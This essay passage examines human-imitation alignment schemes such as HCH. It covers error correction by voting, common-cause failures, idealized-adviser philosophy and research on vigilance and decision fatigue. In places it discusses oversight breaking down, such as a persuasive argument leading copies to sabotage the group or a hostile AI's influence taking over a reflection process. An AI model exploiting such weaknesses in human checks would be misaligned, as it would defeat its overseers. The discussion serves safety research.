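Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher who works on the mathematics of learning, replied that today's researchers face the same risk. If they could plausibly solve the alignment problem, a reliable imitation of them with much more time should solve it too. If the imitation would instead get trapped in a bad way of thinking, the researchers probably will too.

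Kosoy considered this the strongest argument for building AI by imitating people, but she saw ways it could fail. A reliable imitation may be harder to build than an AI that refers to human values explicitly, because imitation doesn't distinguish the features of a person that matter from those that don't. There may also be very little time left once anyone can run one.

The essay accepts that ordinary human life could have similar traps, but argues that HCH differs from it in important ways. HCH is a psychological "monoculture", since everyone in it is the same person. The copies can also tell each other far less than a person can pass on to their future self through memory. And each copy has to produce an answer, which people don't require of their own state of mind the next day. According to the essay, the monoculture would probably make bad patterns easier to fall into, longer lasting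 and stranger.

Kosoy replied to each of these. A copy doesn't have to settle anything if the question is worded properly. For example, somebody could ask the first copy for the most useful thoughts about alignment it can produce in a million iterations. The copy passes the question on with one iteration fewer, as in Ought's chain of workers, and then improves on what comes back. With two-week sessions, the chain amounts to about 38,000 years of work.

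Kosoy accepted that two weeks might be too short for a copy to learn the earlier results, and suggested longer iterations. Each copy would still lack some intuitions that its predecessor couldn't put into words. To address the monoculture, the tree could contain several people. The AI could learn to imitate a whole group, or the members could communicate in some fixed way, such as posting on a forum. Kosoy imagined including everyone who works on preventing AI catastrophes. She wouldn't include the whole world, because the imitation might then pick up the influence of a hostile AI.

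These replies answer a good part of the objection, but they lose some of the advantages of short sessions. A copy that works for six months can forget the article about housing, but it can also become bored or lonely, or change its values without anyone noticing. The comparison with human research is weak for a tree made only of two-hour Hughs. Including many people makes it much fairer, since real research communities contain rivals who didn't all read the same article that morning.

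### How far people can be trusted in unfamiliar situations

Wei Dai, a cryptographer who has written extensively about AI safety, had a broader worry about what people can handle. He saw no reason to think human values were free of two problems that affect image classifiers. A classifier may label ordinary photographs correctly and still fail on a photograph with a few carefully chosen changes, known as an adversarial example. It also becomes less reliable on pictures unlike those it learned from.

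He had previously compared people's faults to software bugs, which cause bad behavior in rare cases. The comparison with machine learning made him more pessimistic. He now thought people probably behave sensibly only in "a small, hard to define region" of the situations they could face, and often behave badly just outside it.

If Dai is right, a session limit keeps Hugh inside the region of familiar conditions only in how long he thinks. He has thought about problems for two hours before, but he has never had to decide what rights to give a new kind of digital mind, using notes from a thousand copies of himself.

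Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, thought the analogy was weaker than it looked. People can reason explicitly and know something about the limits of their knowledge, so they should often be able to tell when a situation is misleading. He expected quick value judgements to be horribly wrong outside familiar circumstances, but wasn't convinced the same was true of careful reasoning. Explicit reasoning has worked well in environments very different from the ones humans evolved in, while image classifiers fail on pictures almost identical to ones they classify correctly.

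Dai agreed that people have a safety mechanism, in that intuition and explicit reasoning check each other and we feel confused when they disagree. But he thought both can be wrong in the same direction, as when someone wants a conclusion to be true, and that we can be so confident in one that it overrides the other. He thought an extremely persuasive but wrong argument could be an adversarial example for explicit reasoning. He suggested that Nazism, conspiracy theories and cults might be cases where other people had exploited such weaknesses, and expected a more powerful manipulator to do better. Shah agreed on balance that such persuasive but wrong arguments probably exist, though he still found the case for them less clear than the case for adversarial examples in image classifiers.

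Another participant asked how a person's values could be wrong about a strange situation when those values are the standard for judging it. Someone who understood neither of two alien situations might be indifferent between them. Dai had no definite answer, but thought some values were clearly more arbitrary than others. A value learned in childhood seemed to him less arbitrary than one caused by a cosmic ray hitting the brain, and he thought a random extension of someone's values to an alien situation was more like the value caused by the cosmic ray.

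Christiano agreed that some inputs make people behave badly, but he disagreed mildly with Dai about how important and tractable the problem was compared with others. He also thought the available solutions were quite different from those for machine-learning systems. He planned to break a dangerous question into pieces simple enough for a person to handle safely.

He defines "simple" by imagining a sensible procedure for choosing questions at random, which sometimes picks a question and then takes one of its sub-questions. If the procedure produces question Q with probability μ(Q), the complexity of Q is −log μ(Q), so simpler questions turn up more often. A sub-question that many different questions lead to turns up more often than any of them and counts as simpler. The plan works if copies can keep splitting questions until every piece is simpler than the simplest question that would make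 Hugh misbehave.

Christiano estimated that ten people writing a question every 30 seconds could test about two million a year. He thought that if they made some effort to choose dangerous questions, they could easily check the equivalent of 100 million random ones. He felt fairly safe assuming that a careful, well-briefed person would withstand all of those. He felt quite unsafe assuming the same for 10³⁰ questions, and didn't know where in between the trouble would start.

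If fewer than one random question in 100 million is dangerous, a tree of a million random questions has less than a 1% chance of containing a dangerous one. But this estimate assumes the questions are random, while those in a tree all descend from one question that was hard enough to need a tree, and the copies keep adding whatever they find persuasive.

Splitting questions also prevents the copies from using some of what Hugh knows. If he speaks French but no copy may see a whole sentence, the copies have to translate with a dictionary. Christiano later said that his particular method of never showing any worker the whole input couldn't provide this protection on its own, although he still considered the general approach plausible.

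### What voting can fix

Another possible defense is to give each question to several copies and take the majority answer. Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785 gives a mathematical reason to expect this to help. If each voter independently has a better than even chance of being right, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the number of voters grows. *Error correction works with above-chance oracles and decorrelated checks*, an essay on a personal notes site, cites an AI system called MAKER that completed a million steps without an error by voting across repeated samples. But MAKER could also verify its answers mechanically, which Hugh won't be able to do for a question about ethics.

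Consider a tree in which each copy asks ten sub-questions and there are six levels below the top. It has

1 + 10 + 100 + ... + 1,000,000 = 1,111,111 nodes.

Suppose each node has a 1 in 100,000 chance of a breakdown that ruins its answer. To be 95% confident that Hugh's chance was that low, the designers would have to watch him get through about 300,000 two-hour sessions without a breakdown, which would take seven and a half careers. Even at that rate, about 11 nodes in the tree would fail on average.

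Now give each question to three copies. If p is the chance that one copy fails, and failures are independent, the chance that at least two of the three fail is

3p²(1 − p) + p³ ≈ 3p².

With p = 1 in 100,000, this is 3 in 10 billion. The expected number of bad majority answers in the whole tree falls from 11 to about 0.0003, so roughly one tree in 3,000 would contain one.

Using copies of a person to guard against each other's errors assumes that the copies fail independently. Christiano imagines that one day in a million he might feel an irresistible urge to watch the world burn. Other copies can guard against this because they are very unlikely to have the urge on the same day. But if a clever argument persuades one copy of Christiano to sabotage the group, showing it to ten copies will persuade all ten. This is a common-cause failure, an error that many copies make together because they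 share a starting state or a question.

Suppose a share c of the breakdown risk is common to all three copies that receive a question. Voting removes almost all of the independent risk but none of the common risk, which leaves about 1,111,111 × cp failures.

| Share of the risk that is common-cause | Expected failures with three votes |
|---|---|
| None | 0.0003 |
| 1% | 0.11 |
| 10% | 1.1 |
| 50% | 5.6 |
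| All | 11.1 |

Even if only 1% of the risk is common-cause, there are more than 300 times as many failures as with full independence. If half the risk is common-cause, asking 101 copies instead of three still leaves 5.6 failures. The last row describes exact copies that start from the same snapshot and receive the same words. They all do the same thing, so the vote is always unanimous and adds nothing.

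The averages also don't show how shared failures cluster. If a particular question confuses Hugh and comes up in a thousand branches, all thousand answers will be wrong. If the fault is in the snapshot, most trees may be fine while a few are bad at every level. The copy who should notice a bad answer is also Hugh, so he may catch 95% of the careless mistakes but hardly any of those caused by how he sees the problem.

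Voting can also require many sessions. The tree needs 3.3 million if the three copies agree on one list of sub-questions, but about 2.3 billion if each copy writes its own list and sends every item to three more copies. A question may also have several good answers, which splits the vote. Christiano gives the example of 99 good answers and one bad one, all equally likely. If copies with good answers can't recognize each other's answers as good, voting may be unable to get the failure rate below 1%.

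### What would remove a shared fault

The easiest remedy is to reword the question. Christiano suggests presenting many random variants with the details changed, and treating Hugh's reaction to each as only one piece of evidence. Five versions take five times as many sessions. The variants should catch a failure caused by an unlucky phrase or a distracting detail, but they won't help if Hugh has the same mistaken intuition about every version. Hugh may also be the wrong person to write them, since he could word all five as questions about housing.

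Using different snapshots helps with anything about Hugh that changes from day to day. Suppose one morning in twenty puts him in a frame of mind that would spoil his answer to a certain question. With a single snapshot, there is a 5% chance that every copy has the problem, however many copies vote. With snapshots from three unrelated mornings, the chance that at least two have it is about 0.7%. The designers have to record Hugh three times and test each version, and they can no longer use only the morning when he seemed at his best. Different snapshots don't help with beliefs and habits Hugh has had for twenty years, because all three will contain them.

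Only different people can correct those. Kosoy's forum would include someone who thinks about loneliness as a medical problem and someone who thinks the housing shortage is exaggerated. This takes more work, because each person has to supply training examples. At 10,000 two-hour examples each, ten people would need to do two and a half careers of work between them. The ten people would still share the weaknesses all humans have. Shah mentioned a discouraging parallel from machine learning: images that fool one neural network tend to fool networks with a different design, so combining several networks mostly doesn't help.

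A vote among different people also no longer defines Hugh's own enlightened judgement. That may be fine for a mathematical proof, where everyone is trying to find the same answer, but it's harder to accept when the voters disagree about values. If Hugh is a vegetarian and the other two voters eat meat, the designers may have settled the question of animal suffering when they chose the voters.

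## The view that no process of reflection has the final say

The designers could try to avoid choosing the voters by giving all three more time to think. If Hugh and the two meat-eaters agree about animals after a thousand years, it hardly matters who had more votes at the start. But they may still disagree, each of them calm, well informed and sure that the others went wrong. Some philosophers think the designers would then have no neutral way to decide who was right, because any test they chose would already favor somebody.

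The problem also comes up when checkers have to decide whether a single thinker has broken down. That's easy if he can no longer add, or believes the library is poisoning him. It's much harder if he is calm and articulate after 3,000 years and cares most about something that nobody alive today understands.

### Galaxy Joe and the puppies

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith imagines meeting such a thinker. Carlsmith's best guess about ethics had been a theory he calls idealizing subjectivism, which fits indirect normativity well. It holds that something is valuable for a person because an idealized version of that person would value it. The idealized person's attitude makes the thing valuable, rather than discovering a value it already had.

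Checking that a robot has kept its values might be simple. Carlsmith's example is Clippy, whose programmers wrote "maximize paperclips" in a particular place in its code. They can make Clippy much cleverer and then look in the same place to check that its goal hasn't changed. People instead have a tangle of desires, habits and half-formed principles, which idealization has to turn into consistent values. On this theory, Hugh's values are whatever the right method of idealization produces, so nobody can reject a method on the ground that it changed his values.

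Most versions of the theory give the idealized person all the relevant facts. Carlsmith points out that a being who could hold so many facts in mind would be very unlike a person. He imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, whom he calls galaxy Joe. Galaxy Joe shows him an ideal world full of tiny mirrored machines that bounce light in complicated patterns, and says that what happens there is a bit like happiness or abstract jazz, but probably not conscious. Carlsmith would rather create a world of happy puppies, which galaxy Joe considers a ridiculously severe mistake. Carlsmith would agree if he went through the same process, but he can't tell whether galaxy Joe sees something precious or has become an alien.

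The same doubt arises in more ordinary cases. Suppose a novel turns most of its readers into egoists. It contains no falsehoods or errors of logic, and an altruist learns that it would convert him too. He now considers the book brainwashing, but if he read it, he would think it had shown him a better way to live.

The test for value drift lets the earlier altruist decide. That seems a sensible precaution, but the egoist can reasonably ask why someone who hasn't read the book would be a better judge.

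### Who chooses the method?

Carlsmith considers whether facts about the world could determine the right way to reflect. They could if everyone who learned all of them ended up with the same values, but the order in which people learn things may matter. In his example, a man meets Suzy, who loves the Stoics and cryptocurrency. He moves to Delaware with her, reads Seneca and starts spending time with libertarians. If he had met somebody else that year, he might have ended up with different values, and reading all the other books later might not erase the difference. The facts also don't determine which of two things a person should give up when they conflict and the person values both for their own sake.

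Hugh could instead choose the method that he presently prefers. But people have conflicting preferences about how to think, and Carlsmith suspects that someone's choice might depend on the weather or on what they had for breakfast. Hugh could then choose different methods at different moments, and those methods could lead him to different values. And if he always follows his present preferences about method, he can never find out that they were a mistake.

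Letting the idealized Hugh choose the method is circular, since the designers need a method to produce him. Requiring only that he approve of the method that produced him is too easy to satisfy. If a kidnapper brainwashed someone into maximizing paperclips, the victim would probably be grateful for the brainwashing, because he would now believe that paperclips are important.

Adding more checks to a process of reflection doesn't give it the final say. Carlsmith considers ten copies of himself who think for a thousand years and take only steps that another ten copies would endorse after thinking about each one for a thousand years. He then asks why not a hundred copies, or a billion years. If the first ten take a thousand steps in all, checking them requires ten million years of thinking, and the checkers' own judgments are still unchecked.

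Carlsmith also thinks the theory can make people too passive. Suppose that what's good is whatever Hugh would believe to be good with full information, and Hugh then gets full information. To learn whether pleasure is good, he has to work out whether he believes it is, and to do that he has to ask whether pleasure is good. At some point he has to make up his mind. Carlsmith concludes that people partly create their values by making such choices, and that they have to do so throughout their reflection. One of his friends worried that his own idealized self might turn out like Voldemort, the Harry Potter villain. Carlsmith thinks the friend is free to reject that self.

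Carlsmith still wants to hear what his idealized selves would say, but he treats them as advisers and trusts them less as they become harder to understand. This approach suits a person, who can listen to several advisers and then decide, but is less useful to designers who have to give an AI one goal.

### An adviser who has lived every life

Philosophers were already debating such advisers in the 1990s. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argued that a person's good can't be what they would want if they were fully informed. Rosati (1995) calls theories that define a person's good this way "Ideal Advisor" accounts.

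Sobel starts from the claim that people can't judge some lives without living them, and that living one life can leave them unfit to judge the next. He gives the example of a first kiss, which he repeats in a later paper, Sobel (2009), *Subjectivism and Idealization*. An adviser who has to compare all the first kisses someone might have had can experience only one of them as a person who has never kissed anybody.

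He therefore considered an adviser who lives the possible lives one at a time, forgets each before starting the next, and gets all the memories back at the end. crazy88 and a co-author point out that suddenly remembering a life may be very different from living it, so the adviser could misjudge lives that made sense only to someone living them. The process might also drive the adviser mad. Designers could require an adviser who stays sane, but perhaps nobody enough like the original person to speak for them would stay sane through the process.

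Sobel also worried that the adviser might give conflicting advice at different times, because its outlook changes. His other worry was that, after experiencing something close to perfection, the adviser might decide that the ordinary person would be better off dead, just as people might judge their own lives too harshly after an accident that damaged their minds.

The forgetting in Sobel's story is close to a reset, except that after a reset the memories never come back. A reset avoids the shock of remembering thousands of lives at once, but then nobody can compare even two of them from memory. In any case, a copy with only two hours wouldn't experience much of a life.

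In a review, Norlin (1995) describes Rosati's doubts that such an adviser could exist and that people would care what the adviser wanted. Suppose a woman freely tells her friends what is wrong with them. Her adviser needs empathy to understand how this feels to them. But if the woman has no empathy, she may not care what an empathetic adviser wants for her. Similarly, someone who hates chocolate doesn't have to order chocolate pie just because an imaginary chocolate-loving self would.

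Suppose she has to choose between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of not noticing how they feel. Fully appreciating each life takes a different kind of character. An adviser who could take on both characters would be so changeable that it would have no personality of its own on which to base a preference.

Sobel traced the difficulty to the limits that idealization removes, which he claimed "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value" (quoted in Murphy 1999). If he is right, a thinker could stay sane for ten thousand years and still lose part of what had made them care about anything.

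### How defenders reply

Norlin thinks Rosati shows only that such an adviser is hard to imagine, not that it couldn't exist. He also points out that her arguments are about an adviser who knows everything about the options. They might not apply to one who knew everything the woman was capable of knowing. Hugh with a good library is closer to this more limited adviser than to galaxy Joe.

In *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Beaulieu (1997) defends the stronger kind of adviser. Rosati had argued that the full-information theory leaves out a person's ideals about what kind of person to become, which can conflict with what currently moves them. Beaulieu responds by counting these ideals as part of what moves the person. This gives the woman without empathy a reason to listen to the adviser if she wishes she were kinder, though it doesn't help if she is happy as she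 is.

Other defenders gave up the demand for a perfect judge. In *Against utilitarianism*, gwern argues that Sobel's objection requires an adviser that never makes mistakes. An adviser that can make mistakes can lack information, change its mind or rank two lives only roughly, as people already do when they choose a favorite ice cream. A reader of gwern's summary added that some pairs of lives may have no exact ranking, just as some heads are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald. Sobel has also become less sure of his objection, writing in a postscript to the 1994 paper that he was no longer certain the theory needs to fit so much into one mind.

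A parliament avoids the amnesia because no member has to remember more than one life. In the version that crazy88 and the co-author describe, a computer simulates many versions of a person from different starting times and along different paths, and some of them vote and trade with each other. However, no member has the experience to compare all the lives. And if most of the paths lead to madness, most members chosen at random would be mad, so somebody has to screen the candidates, which brings back the problem of recognizing a breakdown.

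Yudkowsky answered Sobel in the discussion of *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*. He doubted that someone who has lived a life is always the best judge of it. If he became addicted to heroin, he would think heroin was a great idea, and he didn't want an adviser to count that opinion in heroin's favor. He preferred to let his present values judge his possible future experiences. That protects him from heroin, but it also gives the earlier person the final say, as in the case of the novel.

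He thought the "better off dead" problem might come from the way people feel losses, typically two to two and a half times as strongly as gains of the same size. An adviser that compares ordinary life with its own sees an enormous loss. If it had consistent values over outcomes, it would instead see how much the ordinary person would enjoy each improvement. Another reader thought the obvious advice would be to raise the person to the adviser's level, which must be possible because that is how the adviser was made.

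The defenders can also argue that some conditions for good reflection don't assume which values are right. The philosopher David Enoch argued that idealizing someone makes sense only if there is an independent truth for them to track, just as replacing a watch's weak battery makes sense because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. Sobel, who finds this family of theories the most plausible despite his objections, replied that there is an independent truth about what each option would be like. In a fair test of ice cream, tasters rinse their mouths between flavors and try them in different orders, and the person who designs the test needn't know which flavor ought to win.

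This seems to work for the simpler failures of deliberation. If a tired Hugh misreads a report or imagines pineapple tastes like soap, the designers can show that he is wrong without taking a position on ethics. They can't do that in the case of the altruist and the novel, because the altruist could forecast his life as an egoist perfectly and still not want it.

### Would careful thinkers agree in the end?

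None of this would matter much if careful people ended up with similar values whatever path they took. Suppose two copies of Hugh start with a slight disagreement, and each year of reflection multiplies it by a constant factor. If the factor is 0.99, only 0.004% of the disagreement is left after 1,000 years. If it is 1.01, the disagreement grows to about 21,000 times its original size, unless they reach the most that two people can disagree first. The two cases would be hard to tell apart after watching the copies for only a year or two.

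Vladimir Slepnev, who made the earlier point that instincts act as a safety check, expected reflection to diverge. Wei Dai, who didn't trust instincts in unfamiliar situations, agreed that reflection goes wrong pretty often, but thought the only remedy was to learn to reflect better, perhaps with help from AI. He also noted that people in ideal conditions can put off strange experiences until they are ready for them. That might prevent some damage, though Hugh would still have to decide when he was ready and what to do when his instincts and arguments conflicted.

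History doesn't settle the question. Another participant in their discussion observed that people have tried for thousands of years to work out what is good without reaching much consensus. Dai replied that this is a tiny fraction of the thinking that would be physically possible. Most of those people also had only a few decades to think about it, and plenty of other work to do.

Carlsmith considers convergence an empirical question. He guesses that different thinkers would disagree a lot, and that where each one ended up would depend a fair amount on where they started. But he also expects some agreement. He thinks hardly any of his plausible idealized selves would want to eat as many bricks as possible or fill the universe with helium, so he can safely treat those goals as mistakes even if the selves disagree about harder questions.

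Christiano's position is close to this. He considers an idealized self a useful guide to what is good, but not a workable definition of it. He would idealize in small steps, with the person at each stage approving the next step, and would start with easy ones such as removing the risk of extinction. Once the most urgent problems are gone, people still face hard questions about which further steps are best. Even the easy steps can favor some of a person's conflicting desires over others.

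One of Carlsmith's readers argued that betting on convergence is safe only for people who don't yet know what they value. The case for the bet is that if every path of reflection leads to the same values, people will find them by reflecting, and if the paths lead to different values, none is better than another, so nothing is lost. But if Hugh is already sure that cruelty to animals is wrong, he could lose that conviction by using a method with an arbitrary result. He has more to gain on a question where he has no view, such as how much a fish matters compared with a dog.

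### Histories that judge one another

An online comment on long reflection suggests considering many of its possible histories and using them jointly to judge which are legitimate. A history in which a hostile AI took over would presumably get little support. The others might also show how to prevent such a takeover.

The commenter left the voting rule open. In a simple version, history i gives a share Tᵢⱼ of its trust to history j, and its shares add up to 1. Each history then gets a weight w that satisfies

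wⱼ = Σᵢ wᵢTᵢⱼ.

A history gets a lot of weight if people in heavily weighted histories trust it. Suppose people keep arguing freely in two histories and form a cult in a third. The people in each of the first two histories give 1% of their trust to the cult's history, in case the cult is right, and divide the rest between their own history and the other open-minded one. The cult trusts only its own history. The only weights that satisfy this rule give the cult's history everything, because it receives some trust from the other two and gives them none.

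If histories can't vote for themselves, the cult's weight falls to about 1%. But two cults that trusted only each other would again take all the weight, as long as the open-minded histories gave them any trust. To prevent this, the designers would have to identify the cults in advance. The commenter also worried that nobody could predict such long histories well without modeling the people in them in enough detail for their lives to matter morally.

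### What the four views disagree about

Evidence can't show whether an altruist should trust a novel that would make him an egoist. But most of the dispute about long lives, short sessions and resets depends on how people behave.

| Question of fact | What depends on the answer |
|---|---|
| Does judgement get worse within a few hours? | Whether two hours is short enough, or shorter than it needs to be |
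| Do rested people get careless when they repeat the same kind of task? | How good the training examples from real workers are |
| Does thinking alone change people's values, and by how much? | Whether a long-lived thinker would drift even without outside pressure |
| Can people adapt to long isolation and monotony? | Whether one person could keep going until there were companions and checks |
| Does dwelling on ultimate questions, or on one's own mind, cause distress? | Whether the subject can harm a thinker who has every comfort |
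| How would someone react to being a temporary copy? | Whether every short session would begin with the same disturbance |
| Can many short sessions do the work of a long one? | How much progress a session limit costs |
| How often do copies from one snapshot make the same mistake? | Whether resets and votes remove errors or repeat them |
| Do sane, careful thinkers end up with similar values from different starting points? | Whether the designers would still have to choose among the answers if everything else went well |

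## Whether judgement declines within a few hours

During the Second World War, British airmen on long patrols over the Bay of Biscay watched radar screens for blips from German submarines. The longer they watched, the more blips they missed, although they were well trained and had strong reasons to try hard. The psychologist Norman Mackworth began investigating why in 1943 and published his first results in 1948. Some of his volunteers worked for two hours without a break.

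Shalev describes the task in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*. Volunteers watched a pointer move around a plain white surface, one step every second, and had to report each time it skipped a step, which anyone could do for a minute or so. It skipped 12 times in 20 minutes, or about once per hundred movements.

According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter from the National Academies Press, the share of skips the volunteers noticed fell by about ten percentage points after the first half-hour, then slightly further over the rest of the two hours. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement. In later experiments with other tasks, it was usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it came in the first 15. If Hugh had to watch a clock, a two-hour limit would be far too long, and even Ought's fifteen-minute limit would avoid only about half the loss.

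The loss may be smaller when the task doesn't strain the eyes. Teichner (1972), in *Predicting Human Performance III*, combined 37 studies of simple visual signals. When the signal stayed still, the loss was small and essentially complete after about 35 minutes. It was larger when people had to follow a moving signal, which he attributed to tired eyes. He criticised most of the studies for giving people too little practice, and many for reporting only one figure for every ten to thirty minutes, which hid the period when performance fell fastest.

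Mackworth found two ways to restore people's attention. Volunteers who took a half-hour break after their first half-hour recovered completely. Having to listen for a telephone call while watching the clock made others perform worse overall, but their performance rose sharply when the call came after an hour with a message encouraging them to try harder. This suggests that their capacity to pay attention hadn't simply run out.

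### Why attention fades

Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, review the main explanations for why vigilance declines. Some psychologists think that watching for something rare is hard work and uses up a limited mental resource faster than people can replace it. This fits experiments in which a harder task or a lack of sleep made the decline steeper. Others think the task is so dull that people start to respond without thinking and drift off into their own thoughts. This fits experiments in which people did worse on an easy watching task alone than when they also had a second task, and reported more daydreaming as the session went on.

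Both groups could be right if people do best at a medium level of difficulty. In one experiment, attention held steady under a medium mental load and declined under high and low loads, but researchers haven't always replicated this result.

According to the newer resource-control theory, people have as much attention available after an hour as at the start but get worse at keeping it on the task, because minds wander by default. In *A vigilance decrement comes along with an executive control decrement*, people's control over their attention did decline along with their vigilance. According to opportunity-cost theories, people constantly compare the task with whatever else they could be doing, mostly without realizing it, and gradually stop thinking the task is worth the effort.

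In a recent review, *The vigilance decrement*, Klein and Feltmate (2025) expect that no single explanation of the decline will ever be enough, because several causes often operate at once. Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026) agree in their review, *Advances in vigilance research*, but emphasize new experiments in which more interested or motivated people daydreamed less and kept up their performance better.

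It's also unclear what gets worse. Someone who fails to report a skip may not have noticed it, or may have noticed something and been less willing to report it. In many studies false alarms fell along with correct reports, which suggests that people became less willing to report. They may expect too many signals at first and grow more cautious as they learn how rare the signals are. The evidence that perception gets less sharp is more disputed, according to Klein and Feltmate. In one large study perception seemed to get less sharp, but when other researchers reanalyzed the data, the decline looked more like lapses of attention.

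A reset would fix all of these, but what helps during a session depends on the cause. If Hugh is exhausted, he needs rest. If he is bored, he needs a better question or a reminder of why his answer matters.

### Whether self-control runs out

Sticking with a dull task takes self-control, and for years many psychologists believed that self-control ran out with use. Roy Baumeister and colleagues (1998) called this ego depletion. In their best-known experiment, 67 hungry students came to a room that smelled of fresh chocolate cookies. Some could eat the chocolate, while others had to eat radishes instead. The students then tried puzzles that, unknown to them, had no solution. Those who had resisted the chocolate gave up after about eight minutes, and those who had eaten it after about nineteen. If a few minutes of resisting temptation really had that much effect, a copy of Hugh could run short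 of self-control well before his two hours were up.

Englert and Bertrams (2021), in *Again, No Evidence for or Against the Existence of Ego Depletion*, describe the design that became standard. One group does a task that takes self-control while another does an easier version, and then both groups do a second task that takes self-control. In 2010, Martin Hagger and colleagues published a meta-analysis that combined 198 such tests from 83 studies. The average effect was d = 0.62, where

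d = (control group's average − depleted group's average) / standard deviation of the scores.

If scores follow a normal distribution, the average depleted person does worse than about 73% of the control group. *Ego Depletion in Real-Time* reports a 95% confidence interval of 0.57 to 0.67, so the estimate also looked precise.

But small studies are easier to publish when they find something, so the published ones can exaggerate an effect. Hagger and Chatzisarantis (2016), in *Misguided Effort with Elusive Implications, and Sifting Signal from Noise*, acknowledged that another team had corrected for this and found an effect close to zero. *Understanding Performance Decrements in a Letter-Canceling Task* describes a stricter meta-analysis, which included unpublished work and found a reliable effect on only one kind of task, standardized tests. That exception is a concern for a two-hour human,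 because standardized tests are closer to Hugh's work than most of the other tasks are.

Researchers then ran new experiments, publishing their plans in advance so that they couldn't choose a favorable analysis afterwards. Lurquin, Michaelson and colleagues (2016) used one of the most popular depletion tasks, in which people watch a video while ignoring distractions, and found no effect (*No Evidence of the Ego-Depletion Effect across Task Characteristics and Individual Differences*). The same year, 23 laboratories tested 2,141 people with a shared procedure and found an effect of about d = 0.04.

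Defenders of the theory objected to the 2016 procedure. In the original task, people first got used to crossing out every letter *e* in a text, then had to override that habit when the rules became more complicated. Dang (2016), in *A Multilab Preregistered Replication of the Ego-Depletion Effect*, pointed out that the laboratories had kept the complicated rules but left out the stage that formed the habit. Baumeister and his colleague Kathleen Vohs had approved the procedure beforehand. In a reply quoted in Discover's *The End of Ego-Depletion Theory?*, they said they had accepted it for lack of a better option and promised a multi-laboratory test of their own.

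In *A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect*, Vohs, Schmeichel and colleagues (2021) reported a test with 36 laboratories and 3,531 participants. Each laboratory used one of two procedures for tiring people's self-control. The effect was d = 0.06, which would put the average depleted person below about 52% of the control group instead of 73%. Vohs and colleagues calculated that the data were four times as likely if there was no effect as if there was one of around d = 0.30. In an exploratory analysis, the effect was larger among people who reported more fatigue.

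Researchers still disagree about the effect. Englert and Bertrams think the 2021 test gives no evidence either way. Baumeister and Vohs (2016) had already replaced the simple idea that the brain runs out of fuel with a theory that people save their energy before it runs out. *Self-control and limited willpower* (2024), a review that defends the theory, claims that other researchers can now reliably reproduce the effect, and recommends longer and more tiring tasks. The two large projects are strong evidence against a big effect from a short task, but much weaker evidence about Hugh's second hour, because few experiments of this kind keep people working hard for nearly that long.

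### Longer periods of hard work

Experiments with longer tasks do find changes. Mullette-Gillman, Leong and Kurnianingsih (2015), in *Cognitive Fatigue Destabilizes Economic Decision Making Preferences and Strategies*, gave people 60 to 90 minutes of demanding mental work while a control group watched relaxing videos. Both groups made decisions about uncertain gains and losses before and after. Fatigue made people's preferences and ways of choosing less stable, so Hugh might weigh the same risk differently early and late in his session.

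Antonius Wiehler and colleagues (2022) studied a period closer to a full working day. Two groups spent more than six hours on memory and attention tasks, one doing hard versions and the other easy ones. By the end, the hard group had shifted toward rewards that came sooner or took less effort, even when they were smaller. Brain scans of this group also showed more glutamate in part of the prefrontal cortex, which people rely on for planning and self-control. Glutamate carries signals between brain cells but can harm them in excess. Wiehler and colleagues suggested that people become reluctant to keep thinking hard because it makes glutamate build up, but so far the evidence shows only that the reluctance and the buildup occur together.

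People may start to tire before their answers get worse. *Interstitial Ion Regulation in Cognitive Fatigability and Delayed Recovery*, a 2026 review, describes evidence that activity at the front of the brain can rise during a long task, apparently to compensate for fatigue, and that performance drops after this extra activity subsides. If so, designers who watched only Hugh's answers would get little warning before those answers got worse.

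Short rests may not fully relieve Hugh's fatigue either. In *Neural and computational mechanisms of momentary fatigue and persistence in effort-based choice*, one part of people's fatigue went away with rest, while another kept building up. Both parts made people less willing to work for a reward.

But people can be less willing to make an effort and still be able to think. Phillip Ackerman and Ruth Kanfer (2009) gave students versions of an American college entrance test that lasted three and a half, four and a half, and five and a half hours. The students felt more tired in the longer tests, but their average scores didn't fall. They knew the test would end and probably wanted to do well, so this may show what people can do when they care about the result.

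### Judges, doctors and the order of cases

Researchers have looked for decision fatigue outside the laboratory. *Assessing Decision Fatigue in General Practitioners’ Prescribing Decisions* (Maier, Powell and colleagues, 2024) defines it as a gradual shift toward decisions that take less mental effort.

The most famous example is a 2011 study by Shai Danziger and colleagues of about 1,100 rulings by eight judges in Israeli parole hearings. The judges ruled in the prisoner's favor about 65% of the time at the start of a session and almost never by the end. After a food break, the rate returned to about 65%. The researchers suggested that tired judges made the easier choice of leaving things as they were.

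Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard (2011) replied that the order of the cases wasn't random. The judges tried to finish all the cases from one prison before a break, and usually heard prisoners without lawyers last. Those prisoners won about 15% of their cases, compared with 35% for prisoners with lawyers. Danziger and colleagues answered that the pattern remained when they accounted for whether a prisoner had a lawyer.

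Andreas Glöckner (2016) showed with simulations that good time management could also produce much of the pattern. Rulings in the prisoner's favor took about seven minutes on average, and rejections took about five. Suppose a judge has six minutes left before lunch and can tell roughly how long a case will take. She leaves the seven-minute case until the afternoon and fits in a five-minute one, which is probably a rejection. The last ruling before lunch will then usually be a rejection even if she isn't tired. Glöckner concluded that the original study had probably overestimated the effect, though he didn't rule it out.

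*Decision fatigue among military primary care physicians* still cites the parole study as a demonstration of decision fatigue. It also describes doctors who prescribed more antibiotics as their shift went on, and more opioids for back pain toward the end of the day. In the antibiotics study, by Jeffrey Linder and colleagues (2014), the odds of a prescription were about the same in the first two hours and about a quarter higher in the fourth. That change is far smaller than the one in the parole hearings, and some of it could come from differences between patients who book early and late appointments.

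*An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue* covers 23 articles, 13 of them about health care. One of the 23 analyzed 605,835 forecasts of company earnings. Financial analysts who had already issued many forecasts that day were less accurate and relied more on rules of thumb. But analysts may issue more forecasts on days when a lot is happening and forecasts are harder to get right.

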